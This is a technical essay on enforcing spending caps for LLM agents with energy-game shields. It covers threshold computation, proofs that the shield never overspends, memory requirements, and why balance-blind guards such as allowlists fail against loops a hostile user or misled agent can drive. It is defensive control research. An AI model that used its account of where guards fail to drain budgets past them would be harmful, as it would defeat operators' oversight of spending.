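# Energy-game shields as resource budgets for AI agents, and how much memory they need

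## A spending cap as a game on a graph

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text, chooses actions one at a time to carry out a task. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a web search, a query to a customer database or a card payment. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again to get the next action. Every round uses some resource. Model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word; some tools charge by the call, and others move money directly. A budget limits how much of a resource, such as tokens or money, one run of the agent may use.

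Writing the budget into the agent's instructions does not enforce it, because strangers write some of the text that steers the agent. A customer can keep asking for more, and an error message can make the agent repeat the same loop. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the token count in a ledger, a trusted record that neither the agent nor an outside attacker can change.

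A ledger records spending but doesn't limit it. To keep the agent within its budget, an operator also needs a shield, which is a program between the agent and the world that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action so that a stated property always holds, in this case that spending never exceeds the cap. It is not obvious which actions the shield must block, or how much of the past it must remember to choose them. Energy games, a branch of the theory of games on graphs, make both questions precise.

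### Where shields come from

Shields were first developed for hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to circuits too complex to verify in full, to enforce a few critical properties at run time. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate logic for sensors and timing, but the shield needs only three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

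Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be correct, meaning that the design and the shield together always obey the rules, even where the design alone would break them. A shield could meet this requirement uselessly by keeping both lights red forever, so they also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

Some earlier enforcement methods halted a program when a violation occurred. Hardware such as a traffic light cannot halt, so its shield has to correct a bad output immediately. A shield for an LLM agent has more options, since it can refuse a tool call, ask the model for a different one, or end the run.

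*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both versions have to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge, because no action helps once a sensor can detect the fall. A shield must therefore block every action that would let the environment force a violation later, and the most permissive shield blocks only those actions.

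Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, later built a shield for LLM agents by translating a company's written manual into a game on a finite graph. At some positions the agent chooses a tool call; at the others the environment chooses what the call returns. The shield blocks calls that break a rule at once or make a later breach unavoidable. In their travel-booking example, one rule requires the agent to check the distance of a trip before booking it. Rules like this one restrict which calls may follow which results. Enforcing a budget also requires numbers on the graph's edges, so that the shield can track a running total.

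### Energy games

In *Resource interfaces*, Chakrabarti, De Alfaro and colleagues (2003) asked whether software components that share a power source can do their jobs on the energy available at the start, and how much energy they would need. They modelled the question as a game with a numerical objective and applied it to robot control software and wireless sensor networks. In *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2008) allowed both positive and negative weights. Their robots lose charge as they work and regain it from solar cells or a docking station. Kupferman and Shamash Halevy note in *Energy Games with Weight Uncertainty* that "energy" can also stand for other resources, such as disc space or money.

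An energy game is a two-player game on a weighted graph in which player 1 must keep a running total within limits against every move of player 2. The graph has finitely many positions, and each belongs to one of the players. At least one edge leaves every position, so play never gets stuck. Each edge carries an integer weight, negative for spending. Play starts at a given position with an initial credit *c*. The owner of the current position picks an edge, the weight of that edge is added to the balance, and play moves to the position at the edge's other end. This goes on for ever. After *n* moves with weights w₁, …, wₙ the balance is

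*c* + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

In the basic version, player 1 wins if this number is at least zero after every move. Player 1 loses if it ever drops below zero, even if the next move would have brought it back to zero or above.

A strategy is a rule for choosing which edge to take at each of a player's positions, given the play so far. It is a winning strategy for player 1 if player 1 wins whatever player 2 does. The minimum initial credit of a position is the smallest starting balance with which player 1 can win from there. Bouyer and colleagues point out that these games are determined, meaning that for any position and starting balance, one of the two players has a winning strategy. So if no shield can enforce the cap, a single plan of hostile moves breaks it whatever shield is used.

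Strategies differ in how much memory they need. *Average-energy games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2015) defines a finite-memory strategy in the usual way, as a machine with finitely many memory states, one rule that updates the memory after each move, and another that picks the next edge from the memory state and the current position. A memoryless strategy has just one memory state, so it always takes the same edge from a given position, regardless of the history or the balance. For example, "Always hand a disputed order to a human" is memoryless, while "Refund the first disputed order and hand over the rest" needs one bit of memory.

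### The budget in these terms

A spending cap fits the definition item by item.

| In the energy game | In the agent's budget |
|---|---|
| Balance | The cap minus spending so far, plus any income credited to the budget |
| Initial credit | The cap |
| Weight of an edge | The price of an action, with a minus sign; income has a plus sign |
| Position | The stage of the task, as far as it affects later options and prices |
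| Player 1 | The shield |
| Player 2 | Users, tool outputs, and the agent's choice among allowed actions |

The game treats the agent as the shield's opponent because the shield cannot detect whether the model is working well, has made a mistake, or is following instructions planted in a web page, and its guarantee should hold in every case. Strictly speaking, each of the agent's decisions then consists of two moves. The shield offers a set of allowed actions, and the agent takes one of them, so the cap must hold whichever action it takes.

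To determine whether the cap can hold at all, it is enough to consider shields that offer the agent one action at each decision point. If the shield can win by offering several actions, it can also win by offering any single one of them, since that only takes options away from player 2. The graph can therefore show the agent's decision points as positions of player 1. Solving the game gives the positions and balances from which player 1 can win, and the shield may then allow every action that leads to one of them.

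Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the agent the same way. Their controller may use the whole transcript and act at random. The guarantee covers every controller that takes only permitted actions, so an operator can swap models without recomputing the shield. In their tests with the shield, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

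An energy game assigns no probabilities to what the environment does, so a user who disputes every order counts for as much as one who always pays. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, acknowledges that this worst-case view can be overly conservative. Baheri and Wei instead use logs to estimate how often each action leads to each outcome, and certify an upper bound on the probability of harm. Their result assumes that those odds depend only on the current state and the action. That may be a fair assumption for a file system or a flaky network, but it is a poor one for a customer who has noticed that disputes drain the budget, because he can dispute as often as he likes. Planning for the worst case seems right against hostile users, even though it sometimes means refusing an action that would have turned out fine.

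The correspondence also settles which limit a cap needs. Suppose the cap is B and the agent has paid prices p₁, …, pₙ. Then

p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ B  is the same condition as  B − (p₁ + … + pₙ) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side says that the balance never falls below zero, and it says nothing about a maximum. If the agent only spends, the balance cannot rise above B anyway. If customers' payments flow back into the budget, it can, but a large balance breaks no cap. A lower limit is enough. (With income in the game, the cap applies to net spending. An operator who wants to cap gross spending should give payments a weight of zero.)

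### A shop-support agent

A small example will serve from here on. An agent handles orders for a shop, and its task has four positions.

| Position | Who moves | Options |
|---|---|---|
| D (decide) | Player 1 | Stop: 0, to S. Open an order: −2, to O |
| O (order open) | Player 2, here the user | Pay: +3, back to D. Dispute: 0, to C |
| C (complaint) | Player 1 | Hand over to a human: −1, to S. Refund: −4, back to D |
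| S (stopped) | No choice to make | 0, stays at S |

Play in an energy game never ends, so S has a loop that lets a finished run continue without spending anything. An order that the user pays for increases the budget by a net one unit, while an order that ends in a refund reduces it by a net six.

With a cap of 5, the agent opens an order (balance 3), the user pays (6), the agent opens another order (4), the user disputes it (still 4), and the agent refunds it (0). The cap has held, and the agent, now at D with a balance of 0, can still stop at no cost.

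Suppose the agent is at D with a balance of 2. Opening an order costs 2, which leaves 0 at O. If the user pays, the agent stays within the cap. If the user disputes, play reaches C with a balance of 0, where every option costs at least 1 and so breaks the cap. The shield therefore has to refuse the order at D, even though the balance covers it. With a balance of 3, the shield can allow the order, because 1 unit would remain after a dispute, which is just enough to call in a human.

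Comparing the next price with the balance is therefore not enough, and some shields check even less. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes one that tracks the cap minus past costs and blocks costly actions only after the budget has run out. This rule would let the shop agent open an order when its balance is 1 and immediately overspend. The paper therefore measures how often violations happen and does not claim that the shield alone prevents them.

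*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) presents a forward-looking shield for agents that must reach a goal without running out of a resource, such as battery charge, in surroundings they can only partly observe. For each action and each set of states the agent might be in, the shield stores a threshold, and it allows the action only when the resource level is at least that high. In the shop, the threshold for opening an order is 3.

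Position C shows that when the property is about spending, stopping can itself use up part of the budget. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can halt safely from any state that is not already unsafe, which is reasonable for deleted files or wired payments. Under a spending cap, a shield that relies on handing over to a human has to reserve enough of the budget to cover the handover.

### Three kinds of limit

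Bouyer and colleagues distinguish three conditions on the balance, all of which can apply to agents. A plain spending cap, as in the shop example, sets only the lower limit.

An allowance that refills adds a weak upper limit, a maximum above which extra credit is lost without causing a failure. Suppose a search service grants an agent ten calls a minute and lets at most fifty unused calls build up. An agent that has 45 unused calls and waits a minute will have 50, losing the other five. If the maximum is *b*, a move of weight *w* changes the balance from *r* to min(*r* + *w*, *b*), and player 1 still loses only if the balance falls below zero. The batteries of Ajdarów and colleagues work similarly, except that a charging station always fills them to capacity. In an energy game with a weak upper limit, a positive weight at least as large as the maximum has the same effect.

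With a strict upper limit, exceeding the maximum also loses the game. In *Average-energy games*, Bouyer and colleagues use the example of a machine that draws oil from a tank whose level must stay between a minimum and a maximum. Similarly, an agent that orders stock for a storeroom with space for forty boxes fails if the shelves are empty when a customer's order has to go out, or if a delivery does not fit.

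For example, suppose the shop agent is at O with a balance of 4 and the user pays 3. Under the plain cap, the balance becomes 7. Under a weak upper limit of 5, it becomes 5. Under a strict upper limit of 5, the shield loses because the user's payment takes the balance over the limit.

With the first two kinds of limit, if player 1 can win with a starting balance of 3, they can also win with any higher balance up to the maximum. This isn't always true under a strict upper limit. For example, the storeroom can accept a delivery of ten boxes when it holds 25 but not when it holds 35. Bouyer and colleagues note that a minimum initial credit therefore makes no sense under a strict limit, since player 1 may be able to win from one balance but not from a higher one. A shield for the storeroom cannot rely on a single threshold per action, as the shop's shield can.

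## Working out which actions the balance can cover

The shop's shield needs one threshold per action, and with only four positions, anyone can find the thresholds by following each branch to its end. A real support workflow may have hundreds of positions and many loops, so its operator needs a general method. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Games* (Brim, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2011) gives one that computes the minimum initial credit of every position. It is a kind of value iteration, which starts with a guess for each position and corrects the guesses until they are consistent. One subtraction then gives each action's threshold.

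### Value iteration

Consider an edge of weight *w* from position *u* to position *v*, and write f(*v*) for the minimum initial credit of *v*. A balance of *r* at *u* becomes *r* + *w* at *v*, where player 1 needs at least f(*v*). So *r* must be at least f(*v*) − *w*, and it must not be negative either. The threshold of the edge is therefore

t = max(f(*v*) − *w*, 0).

Actions that use up the resource have negative weights, so subtracting the weight adds the amount used. An action that uses 2 units and leads to a position where player 1 needs 1 has a threshold of 3.

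At their own positions, player 1 can choose the edge with the smallest threshold, so f(*u*) is the minimum of the thresholds. At player 2's positions, player 1 has to be ready for the worst move, so f(*u*) is the maximum. These rules are circular on a graph with loops. In the shop, for example, the credit needed at D depends on the credit needed at O, and vice versa. Value iteration resolves this circularity as follows.

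1. Give every position the value 0.
2. Compute a new value for every position from the old ones. For each edge leaving the position, work out max(value of successor − weight, 0). Take the smallest result if the position belongs to player 1 and the largest if it belongs to player 2.
3. Replace any value above |V|·W by infinity, where |V| is the number of positions and W is the largest weight on any edge, ignoring signs.
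4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Ignoring the cutoff in step 3, the value of a position after *k* rounds is the balance player 1 needs there to survive the next *k* moves. When *k* = 0, any balance that isn't negative is enough. Each round adds one more move to survive, so the values never fall. They also never exceed the minimum initial credit, because a balance that lets player 1 survive forever is also enough for *k* moves.

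Without the cutoff, the value of a position from which no starting balance is enough would keep rising forever. The cutoff is safe because if player 1 can win from a position with some starting balance, they can do so with a fixed plan under which no loop lowers the balance overall. Removing the loops from a path then never reduces its total loss, so the worst case is a path that visits no position twice. Such a path has at most |V| − 1 moves, and each lowers the balance by at most W. If a position's value exceeds |V|·W, no starting balance is enough.

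### The shop, solved

The shop has four positions and its largest weight is 4, so the cutoff is 16. The values settle long before they get there.

| Round | S (stopped) | D (decide) | O (order open) | C (complaint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, C rises to 1 because handing over a complaint uses fewer units than the other way of ending it. In round 2, O rises to 1 because the user may dispute the order. In round 3, opening an order would require 3 units at D, but D stays at 0 because the agent can stop without using any units. No value changes in round 3, so these are the minimum initial credits, which determine the thresholds.

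| Action | Price | Credit needed at the next position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 (at S) | 0 |
| Open an order | 2 | 1 (at O) | 3 |
| Hand over to a human | 1 | 0 (at S) | 1 |
| Refund | 4 | 0 (at D) | 4 |

Opening an order is the only action whose threshold is higher than its price. The threshold is 3, which matches the result of working through the shop by hand. A shield that checked only the price would open an order at a balance of 2. After a dispute, it would either let the handover take the balance to −1 or block both ways of resolving the complaint and leave it open. The 3 units from a paying user don't lower the threshold, because the user can choose not to pay.

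To see the cutoff at work, suppose the shop's agent may neither stop nor hand over, so it must open orders forever and refund every dispute. A user who disputes every order then drains six units per loop. The values of D, O and C rise together, reaching 6 in round 3 and 12 in round 6, and the cutoff sets all three to infinity by round 9. No cap is large enough for this agent, and the operator learns this before the first order. Brim and colleagues use a tighter cutoff, the sum of the largest single deductions possible at each position. Here that is 2 at D plus 4 at C, or 6, and value iteration sets all three positions to infinity by round 5.

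### Why the shield never overspends

The shield allows an action exactly when the balance meets that action's threshold. Before the run begins, the operator checks that the cap is at least the minimum initial credit of the first position. The shield then ensures that, after every move, the balance is at least the minimum initial credit of the current position. This follows by induction on the number of moves.

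The promise holds at the start, because the operator has checked it. Now suppose that it holds at a position *u* with balance *r*.

If *u* is a decision point of the agent, f(*u*) is the smallest threshold among the actions there. Since *r* ≥ f(*u*), the shield can allow at least one action. Every allowed action has a threshold t with *r* ≥ t ≥ f(*v*) − *w*, so the new balance, *r* + *w*, is at least f(*v*), and the promise holds at the next position.

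If *u* belongs to player 2, f(*u*) is the largest threshold of any move from *u*. The balance then meets the threshold of every move a user or tool could make, and the same inequality gives *r* + *w* ≥ f(*v*).

Minimum initial credits are never negative, so the balance is never negative either. The agent cannot overspend, and it never reaches a decision point with no allowed action. This holds however the agent chooses, as long as the graph is accurate. If an action can cost more than its edge shows, the inequality fails at that edge.

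This shield is also the most permissive one, because it blocks only the actions it must. If the balance *r* is below an action's threshold, that threshold is positive and so equals f(*v*) − *w*. Taking the action would then leave a balance below f(*v*). From there player 1 has no winning strategy, so player 2 has one, because energy games are determined.

### Storing the thresholds as a template

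Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, turn these thresholds into an object of their own. A quantitative strategy template assigns to each position of player 1 and each balance a set of allowed edges, and a higher balance never removes an edge from the set. It is enough to store one number per edge, the lowest balance at which the edge becomes available. The template built from the thresholds above is the best possible for an energy game. Every strategy that follows it wins from any position where the starting balance is sufficient, and every winning strategy follows it. (One line of the printed proof subtracts a weight where it should add it, but the argument goes through once the sign is corrected.)

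Ordinary solvers return a single winning strategy, such as always taking the edge with the lowest threshold. That strategy is memoryless, but it is useless in the shop because it always stops at D, so it avoids overspending without ever selling anything. The template lets the agent stop, and also lets it open orders whenever the balance is 3 or more. Having both options matters more for a shield than for most controllers, since the model is supposed to choose between them.

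Anand and colleagues had in mind robots such as one that finds a doorway blocked by people and needs another route its battery can still cover. At run time, the robot picks the edge most likely to succeed among those its charge allows. If some edges become unavailable, the thresholds stay correct as long as every position keeps at least one of its lowest-threshold edges. In the shop, the refund system can go offline without affecting the other thresholds, because handing a complaint to the human desk takes fewer units than refunding it. If the desk closes for the night, a refund is the only option left. C and O then need 4 units each, and the threshold for opening an order rises from 3 to 6.

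The shield's thresholds have to account for the closure before the shield allows the order, though. If the desk closes while an order is open and the balance is 1, new thresholds come too late. An operator who expects closures should put them into the graph as moves of player 2.

To test how often thresholds need recomputing, Anand and colleagues took games from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for programs that build controllers from specifications, and translated them into games with weights. They kept graphs of up to 500,000 positions and weights of up to 100,000, which left 245 games. In each game they deleted player 1's edges one at a time, at random, until some optimal value changed, and they averaged the number of deletions over ten repetitions. They usually had to delete a considerable share of the edges before any value changed. This is encouraging for random faults, such as a tool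 that times out, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker, who would target the handover directly.

Two further experiments tested templates that combine a balance with rules that play may visit certain positions only finitely often. Anand and colleagues gave their program a weighted game, added five such rules one at a time, and compared it with their own implementation of an earlier algorithm that starts from scratch after each rule. Their program was sometimes slower on easy games, but about 10,000 times faster on the hardest. In exchange for this speed, the combined templates can miss positions from which player 1 could win. When the rules covered 25, 50 and 75 percent of the positions, the program missed part of the winning region in 10, 30 and 28 of the 245 games, or about 9 percent of all runs. Such a shield would block some tasks that the agent could have completed within budget,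 but it would not let the agent overspend.

Pure energy games don't have this problem, and neither do budgets combined with prohibitions, such as never booking a trip before checking its distance. With such rules, an operator can first solve the game for the rules alone, delete every action they block, and run value iteration on what is left. Two budgets are harder to handle because the move that saves one may drain the other, so thresholds computed separately for tokens and money can't simply be checked side by side.

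### How long the computation takes

Each round of value iteration looks at every edge once. In a bad case, only one value rises per round, and only by 1, so it can need about |V|²·W rounds. Brim and colleagues avoid most of this work by keeping a list of positions whose values are out of date. When a position's value rises, the algorithm checks only the positions with an edge leading to it and adds any that are now out of date to the list. Each value rises at most |V|·W + 1 times, and each rise takes time proportional to the number of edges entering and leaving the position. The total time is O(|V|·|E|·W), where |E| is the number of edges and the O means "up to a constant factor". For a workflow with 1,000 positions, 5,000 edges and weights up to 100, |V|·|E|·W is 500 million, and an ordinary computer can probably handle a computation of that size in seconds or minutes.

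The method also saves memory. Brim and colleagues point out that one could instead build an expanded graph, in which each position pairs an original position with a balance, and search it for a way to avoid forbidden pairs. Value iteration solves the same problem but stores one number per original position.

Because W is a factor in the bound, the choice of unit matters. If the operator counts single tokens and one call can use 200,000, then W is 200,000. Counting in thousands reduces W to 200 and makes the bound 1,000 times smaller. Rounding is safe if the operator rounds each action's token use up and rounds income and the cap down, although the shield will then block a few actions that it could have allowed.

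The plain method is often as slow as the bound permits. Cadilhac, Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *Fast value iteration*, call it "prohibitively slow in practice" and left it out of their experiments because it so often runs out of time. The delay comes from loops that lose a little on each lap. In a worked example by Anand and colleagues with eight edges, six have their final thresholds after the first round, while the other two rise by 1 per round until both are infinite in round 17. The algorithm that Cadilhac and colleagues tested adds up all the payments up to the next income in a single step. A related solver called QDPM was almost ten times faster still. These methods compute the same minimum initial credits, so an operator can change the solver without changing the shield.

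Better guarantees now exist for very large weights too. Energy games are closely related to mean-payoff games, in which player 1 wants the long-run average weight to be at least zero. Player 1 can win the energy game from a position, given enough starting credit, exactly when player 1 can win the mean-payoff game from there. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_{\infty}$ Contractions*, gave an algorithm that decides both games in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Its running time depends on the number of digits in the weights, not their size. An internal OpenAI model found quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games at about the same time, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them among its results in theoretical computer science. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is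 still open. This hardly matters for budgets, since an operator can choose the unit and most workflows are small.

### When a counter is enough

Many budgets don't need this computation. Suppose that the agent can stop at every decision point, that stopping uses none of the budget then or later, and that the full amount an action uses is deducted when the agent takes it. In the game, only edges of player 1 then have negative weights. Value iteration starts with 0 everywhere. Each position of player 1 stays at 0 because the agent can stop without using anything, and each position of player 2 stays at 0 because none of its moves has a negative weight. The values are stable after one round, and the threshold of each action is the amount it uses.

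The most permissive shield is then a counter that compares the amount the next action would use with the balance. A counter is often enough for a cap on tokens alone, because the program around the model can end the run by not calling it again. The counter also needs the amount before each call, which takes some care when the model's answers vary in length. For such a budget, a graph and a solver would only add more places for mistakes.

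The game is useful when an action leads to later spending that the agent can't avoid. In the shop, opening an order can do this because a dispute requires at least a handover. Renting a server does it too if the server goes on charging until someone pays to move the data off it. In these cases, the action's immediate price is less than the balance the agent needs, and value iteration calculates the difference.

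The minimum initial credits can also turn the problem back into one that a counter can handle. Cadilhac and colleagues build their framework on an old technique called potential reduction, which shifts costs along the edges of a graph without changing the total of any loop. In the shop, the counter would show only the free part of the balance, which is the balance minus the minimum initial credit of the current position. Each edge's new weight is its old weight plus the credit needed where the edge starts, minus the credit needed where it ends.

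| Move | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Open an order | −2 | −3 |
| User pays | +3 | +4 |
| User disputes | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over to a human | −1 | 0 |
| Refund | −4 | −3 |

An order now takes 3 units from the balance, including 1 for a possible handover. The agent gets that unit back if the user pays, and the handover itself takes no units. Overall, an order still adds 1 unit if the user pays and takes 6 if it ends in a refund. Every decision point now has an exit that takes no units, and no move by player 2 takes any, so checking whether the free balance covers the units an action takes gives exactly the same decisions as the thresholds.

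An operator could have guessed the extra unit in such a small shop. It would be harder to guess that the surcharge on an order becomes 4 when the human desk is closed, or what the surcharge should be in a workflow where one complaint can lead to another.

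## Where memoryless strategies are enough and a memoryless shield is not

A shield that uses thresholds has to check the balance before every action. A simpler shield would permit a fixed list of actions at each stage of the task, whatever the balance. But a shield has to use the balance to leave the agent free enough to do its job. A winning strategy in an energy game only has to keep the balance from falling below zero. Bouyer and colleagues state that if player 1 can win from a given position and starting balance, a memoryless strategy is enough, both with a lower limit alone and with a weak upper limit added.

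### Why one choice per position is enough

The thresholds give a short proof that memoryless strategies are enough. At each of their positions, let player 1 always take the edge with the smallest threshold, settling any ties in advance. That threshold is the position's minimum initial credit, so the threshold shield allows the edge at every balance *r* from which player 1 can win. Since the shield never lets the balance fall below zero, the strategy wins from every such balance.

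This strategy does not depend on *r*. In the shop, an agent following it stops at D and hands every complaint at C to a human, whether it has 1 unit left or 1,000.

The proof relies on the fact that more balance is never worse in these games. A higher balance allows every edge that a lower one allows, and it remains at least as high as the lower one after the same move, since *r* ≤ *r*′ implies *r* + *w* ≤ *r*′ + *w*. An edge that is good enough at the smallest winning balance is therefore good enough at every larger one, so player 1 never has a reason to switch edges.

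A weak upper limit *b* preserves this property, because min(*r* + *w*, *b*) ≤ min(*r*′ + *w*, *b*). The computation changes only in that a value above *b* counts as infinite, since the balance can never get that high. For example, if the shop's budget could hold at most 2 units, the agent could never open an order, which needs 3. Under a strict upper limit, extra balance can do harm, so the proof fails.

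*Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) proves a much more general theorem of this kind. Roughly, suppose an ordered scale, such as the balance in an energy game, can track how a play is going, and a higher place on the scale never removes an option. Then one player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the position, even if the graph is infinite.

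### What the attacker has to remember

With only a lower limit, the theorem also holds for player 2. If no shield can enforce a cap, a hostile user can force the agent to exceed the cap with one fixed response per position, such as disputing every order. A tester therefore only needs to consider fixed responses to show that a cap can't be enforced. But breaking a badly built shield may take a particular sequence of moves.

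Bouyer and colleagues state this half of the theorem for weak upper limits too, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose an allowance holds at most 5 units and is full. The user has two options:

- order a report, which uses 4 units and ends the run;
- trigger a refill of 2 units, followed by a check that uses 2 units, after which the user chooses again.

If the attacker orders the report at once, 1 unit is left. If it triggers the refill every time, the balance moves between 5 and 3 forever. Neither fixed choice overdraws the allowance, but triggering the refill once and then ordering the report does. The refill adds nothing because the allowance is already full, the check leaves 3 units, and the report then takes the balance to −1. The attacker needs one bit of memory to choose differently on the second visit. Player 1's half of the theorem still holds, so if a shield for a refilling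 allowance has a winning strategy, it has a memoryless one.

### Checking who wins

Memoryless strategies also make it easy to check a claim about who wins. When the balance has only a lower limit, deciding whether player 1 can win from a given position and balance is in NP ∩ coNP. This means that a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

A memoryless strategy for player 1 can serve as proof of a "yes" answer. Deleting the edges it never takes leaves a graph in which only player 2 has choices. The strategy wins if no reachable loop lowers the balance overall and the starting balance covers the worst loop-free route. A standard shortest-path algorithm checks both conditions in polynomial time. A memoryless strategy for player 2 can prove a "no" answer, and the check is similar. An operator who buys a shield could ask the supplier for such a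 proof and verify it without trusting the supplier's solver.

A weak upper limit *b* has to be handled indirectly, because the attacker's strategy may use memory. One can solve the game with the lower limit alone, then delete every position where player 1 needs more than *b* and every position from which player 2 can force play into a deleted one. Repeating this until no more positions are deleted takes at most |V| rounds, and the final credits are correct for the weak limit. Each round only requires solving lower-limit games, so this question is also in NP ∩ coNP.

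For a long time nobody knew whether an algorithm could find the answer in polynomial time as well as check it. Dorfman and Zwick still called this a major open problem for mean-payoff games in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (October 2026). Lu, Xiao and Fang solved it a month later in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (November 2026). Their algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and improves both in rounds that at least halve the gap between what the two strategies guarantee. The number of steps depends on the size of the graph and not on the size of the weights.

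Bouyer and colleagues had already shown how to carry such a result over to energy games with a lower limit. They let player 2 send play back to the start after every move. If player 2 can force the balance below zero, player 2 can repeat that stretch of play forever, which makes the long-run average negative. The new algorithm therefore answers the question that Soleymani and Farina's quasipolynomial algorithm left open. It is unlikely to change how anyone computes a budget, because the bound on one of its subroutines grows with the sixtieth power of the number of variables. Value iteration is still the sensible choice for a support workflow.

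### Winning is not the same as leaving the agent free

The theorem guarantees one good choice at each position for player 1, whereas a shield should leave the agent as many choices as it safely can. A filter is *balance-blind* if the actions it allows depend only on the position, not on the balance or the history. A memoryless strategy is the strictest balance-blind filter because it allows only one action per position.

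In the shop, the strategy from the proof never opens an order, but other filters that ignore the balance do better. For example, a filter could block only refunds. Opening an order then takes 2 units, plus 1 in reserve for a handover, and a user who pays adds a net unit, so a cap of 3 is enough for a run of any length.

| Rule | Smallest cap | Opens orders | Gives refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | Never | Never |
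| Allow everything except refunds | 3 | Always | Never |
| Check the thresholds | 0 | With a balance of 3 or more | With a balance of 4 or more |

The second rule is reasonable for a shop that wants humans to handle all its complaints. But it blocks a refund of 4 units even when the balance is 1,000, and the operator can't fix this by adding refunds to the list. Opening an order and giving a refund are each safe at some balances, but a filter that always allows both also allows the loop of disputed and refunded orders. Each lap uses 6 units, so a shop that starts with 1,000 units overspends on lap 167.

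### Why a balance-blind filter must break every costly loop

The shop illustrates a general limit. Suppose first that there is no income, so every weight is zero or negative. Suppose also that a balance-blind filter allows a loop that costs *k* units per lap, where *k* is at least 1, and that play can reach this loop. The agent chooses among the allowed actions, and its choices count as player 2's. Player 2 can therefore steer play into the loop and keep it there. The filter can't tell one lap from another, so it allows the same actions each time. Starting with *c* units, total spending exceeds *c* by lap

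⌊*c*/*k*⌋ + 1

at the latest, where ⌊*c*/*k*⌋ is *c*/*k* rounded down. A higher cap only postpones this. To be safe, the filter has to block at least one action in every costly loop that play could otherwise reach.

When the game includes income, the same argument applies to every loop whose weights sum to less than zero. The shop's refund loop is one of these. The loop in which the user pays gains one unit per lap, so it can stay.

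Blocking the losing loops is also nearly sufficient. Once they are blocked, the balance can't fall lower than it could on a route that visits no position twice, so a cap that covers the worst such route is safe. An operator can check a balance-blind filter with the same shortest-path algorithm used to check a memoryless strategy.

Such a filter suits an agent that works through a fixed sequence of steps, such as reading an invoice, looking up the supplier and filing the result. Even without loops, it can block useful actions because it ignores the balance. If a task has two optional purchases at 3 units each and the cap is 5, the cap allows either purchase but not both. The filter has to forbid one in advance, while a shield that tracks the balance can let the agent choose.

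An operator can get round the limit by adding positions to the graph, but the added positions serve as memory. Suppose an agent can search the web repeatedly, at 1 unit per search, with a cap of 10. A balance-blind filter has to forbid searching, because each search leads back to the same position, where the agent can search again. If the operator replaces that position with eleven, labelled "no searches so far" to "ten searches so far", the loop disappears. The filter can then allow ten searches, because the position records how many the agent has made. The expanded graph does this for every game, by making the balance part of each position.

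### Guards that judge one call at a time

Many existing guards for LLM agents are balance-blind. An allowlist permits certain tools and refuses all others. A content filter examines each message or tool call by itself. A rule that no refund may exceed 4 units is also balance-blind, so an attacker can obtain a thousand small refunds in a row without breaking it.

The same problem arises in newer guards with other kinds of rules. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for AI agents, notes that a stateless policy such as an allowlist cannot refer to anything that changes during the run. Its example is Progent, an earlier guard whose rules, written by an LLM for each task, constrain only individual tool calls. To adapt between steps, Progent sends each tool's output back to an LLM, which rewrites the rules. This could in principle tighten the rules as money runs out, but it makes a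 poor spending limit because the LLM reads text that an attacker may have written. Subtracting each expense in the ledger limits spending without that exposure.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reviews prompting, access control, guardrails inside the agent and content filters, and concludes that none of them can enforce a policy that depends on the path the agent has taken. It recommends an external mechanism that judges each proposed action in the context of the full execution path. The full path is the right scope for policies in general, but a shield for a single budget needs much less information. If two histories lead to the same position with the same balance, the same continuations are safe after both. The shield therefore needs to track only the position and the balance, and can ignore details such as which customers complained and in what order.

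*LEANGUARD* (2026) comes close to what a budget requires. It describes a guard written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. The guard can allow or block an action based on the state of the company's systems, earlier actions, or whether the agent has already attempted the operation. The guard takes these facts from trusted evidence, not from the agent's own account. A balance read from the ledger would fit as another such fact.

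### The size of the memory

A balance between 0 and *U* has *U* + 1 possible values, so storing it takes log₂(*U* + 1) bits, rounded up. A budget of a million tokens takes 20 bits, and a budget of $100 counted in cents takes 14. The shield also needs the current position as input, as does every strategy in an energy game, including the memoryless ones.

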